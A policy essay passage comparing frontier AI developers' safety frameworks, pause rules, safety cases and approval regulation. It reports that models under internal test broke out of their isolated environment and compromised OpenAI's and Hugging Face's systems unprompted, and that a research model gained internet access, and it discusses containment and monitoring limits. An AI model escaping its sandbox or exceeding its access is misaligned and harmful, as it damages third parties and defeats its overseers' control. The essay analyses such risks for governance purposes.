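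The earliest policies used the no-release default. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that the first three policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI kept a version of this in its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". For a model with "Critical" capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

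That promise depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards are needed, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also leave the decision to grant an exemption to a body within the company. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's policy leaves approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Anthropic's policy calls for a case explaining how the company has reduced risks "to acceptable levels".

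The 2025 revision also made OpenAI's promise depend on what its rivals do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company said it wouldn't do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Anthropic's policy already had a similar reservation, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case.

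Relaxing safeguards once an equally dangerous model is available makes sense for one company acting alone, because keeping a second model back may prevent little harm. The reasoning works less well when several companies adopt it, because the first to relax its safeguards gives all the others permission to follow. A promise to stay more protective than the rival should slow this down, but two companies can't both be more protective than each other. The first company may also relax its safeguards by mistake, or because it wrongly believes that another company already has.

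Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The third version no longer committed it to do this regardless of what other companies did, and separated its own plans from what it thought the whole industry should do, in effect replacing a requirement with a recommendation. Anthropic argued that one careful company stopping alone wouldn't make the world much safer. That may be true, but the company made the promise when the safeguards seemed attainable and withdrew it as the deadline approached.

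OpenAI's document for regulators doesn't include the clause about rivals. SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework, so a competitor's carelessness shouldn't excuse it from doing so in California. But OpenAI can change the framework itself, whereas firms in the car and grid cases had to persuade an authority before departing from a rule. It submits material changes to its boards or their committees for oversight, and publishes the changes, with reasons, within 30 days after making them.

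### What developers could show in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, at least one developer had failed to control its own models. In an internal test, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier.

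OpenAI then applied the no-release logic to its own models at an earlier stage, during training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule under which monitoring tools raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they pause the run. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, which is unusual among the rules above. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with its safety research.

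Despite the upgrades, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These measures resemble the compensating measures used for old grid equipment. OpenAI couldn't guarantee that a model wouldn't try to break out, so it built stronger containment and a faster way to shut the model down. Both are useful, and an inspector could test them. They are less effective once a model is publicly released, because customers want to connect it to the internet and their own systems. Monitoring also has limits, since the reasoning that monitors read doesn't always show a model's aims.

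It's also unclear what OpenAI had to demonstrate before it resumed. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, finds almost no published standards for when a developer may restart after a pause. Policies typically say that the risk must be "reduced to an acceptable level", which the post calls a tautology. The exception is the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five levels. One proposal would set a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, but it doesn't define adequate safeguards for each capability.

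A safety case could fill this gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

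In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. But the company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

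One leading developer has said fairly openly that it can't yet produce the kind of evidence that regulators of aircraft and reactors expect, but it kept building and releasing models. In the same month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy allowed this if the company judged those safeguards sufficient. The safeguards may well have been good, but a reader of the policy can't tell what result would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

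Anthropic, by contrast, told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Axios noted that both companies were slowing or limiting some releases but neither was stopping.

### The case for withholding release

A ban on release makes failure expensive without officials having to impose a fine. The developer loses sales every month until it finds a safeguard, so in terms of the earlier research model, the penalty grows automatically. The developer also has an unusually direct way to end the loss: spending more on safety research. Catalyst makers wanted the car standards enforced because enforcement would help them sell catalysts, and a firm rule could similarly create customers for companies that build or test AI safeguards.

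Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have tended to act after disasters. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. A society can recover from an air crash and improve the rules, but may not recover from the worst AI accidents. Mark and Scher conclude that developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are aligned and safe.

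They describe how "approval regulation" might work, drawing on the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A developer would need permission at several stages, possibly including training, giving customers access and publishing the weights. The reactor model is perhaps the most useful, because it requires separate permission to build and to operate. A ban on release alone would leave a large gap, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. The Hugging Face incident, for example, happened during internal testing. OpenAI's framework for regulators covers internal use only "in some cases".

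Companies have asked for something similar. OpenAI wants governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to help with "pacing", so that safety keeps up with capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A company that wants to be careful has reason to prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. But as long as the companies decide what counts as adequate, the proposal has the same weakness as their existing policies.

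### Rival countries

The most common objection is that a country that holds back its own models will fall behind one that doesn't, and will still face the danger from a developer it can't control. OpenAI acknowledges in its November proposal that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems.

A release rule can reach foreign developers if it applies to everyone who sells in a market. Volvo, Saab and Honda all had to meet American emission limits, and some of the best technology came from them. But such a rule doesn't cover a foreign government's private use of a model, or weights that anyone can download, so those cases need agreements between countries. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026) recorded the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The declaration expresses a shared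 interest but doesn't by itself restrict anyone.

Mark and Scher add that control over release could help a country compete by stopping developers from handing valuable technology to rivals. That supports restricting who gets a model, which isn't quite the same as making the model safe. The objection also assumes that a lead is worth most if a country uses it to build more capable models. A country with a six-month lead could spend three of those months on safeguards and still be ahead, as long as it knew how large its lead was.

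### Expertise inside the companies

Another objection is that no official could judge whether a model is safe enough. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump said after the accord. Guha and colleagues found around 2023 that no US agency was well placed or funded to audit AI systems, and warned that it's notoriously hard to ensure outside auditors are independent and accurate.

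The EPA began from a similar position in 1972 and caught up using subpoenas, hearings and evidence from suppliers. Governments can also hire experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. But AI companies hire these experts too, which is a problem for governments. Another contributor now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers works at OpenAI.

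Speed is harder to fix, and Mark and Scher themselves warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and an agency takes 60 days to review each one, every model is released only a month before the next one is finished. The agency could review families of models together, or look closely only at models that cross a new danger threshold. Either would save time but miss some surprises.

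Guha and colleagues also fear that licensing would favour large incumbents, which can afford the paperwork. Exempting small developers, as California largely does, addresses much of this concern as long as only rich companies can train the most dangerous models, but it becomes a worse solution as training gets cheaper.

### Requirements that nobody can specify

A ban on releasing a model needs a condition for lifting it, but nobody can confidently write one for the worst risks. Guha and colleagues argue that rules can backfire when they don't match the harm they target. They cite a 2010 breakthrough in synthetic biology that raised fears that amateurs would create new diseases, which didn't happen. A government that had halted work in the field would have lost the benefits without improving safety. They recommend that governments first collect better evidence, such as reports of harmful incidents.

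By late 2026 there was more evidence of that kind. *Trust but Verify* describes serious, documented risks that had been hypothetical a year earlier, including models that exploited unknown software flaws. This weakens the comparison with synthetic biology, but the missing condition is still not met, because a government may know that a model is dangerous without knowing what would make it safe.

Safety cases reduce what a regulator needs to know, because the developer makes the argument and the regulator only has to find its weak points. Judge Leventhal did something similar in 1973, when he showed that the EPA's calculation was unreliable without knowing the right answer himself. A regulator with that power could refuse a bad case, but it would still need some idea of how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise it would end up approving every polished document or refusing everything.

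Legislators could also split the duty, since developers can already meet some parts of it and inspectors can check those parts. A rule could forbid a developer to train its most capable models unless it can shut them off within a minute, keep them off the internet and protect their weights to a defined level. The same rule could require documentation and outside review of whether a model has acquired aims of its own, until better tests exist. However, companies might meet the measurable requirements and treat the rest as a formality.

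Liability is another alternative. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that the risks will fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Under liability, courts would decide after an incident whether a safeguard had been achievable, so nobody would need to specify it beforehand. The Hugging Face incident has already led to a class action against OpenAI. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. In the example with invented figures, the developer already expected to lose everything in a catastrophe but still preferred to release the model at risks up to five times higher than the public should accept.
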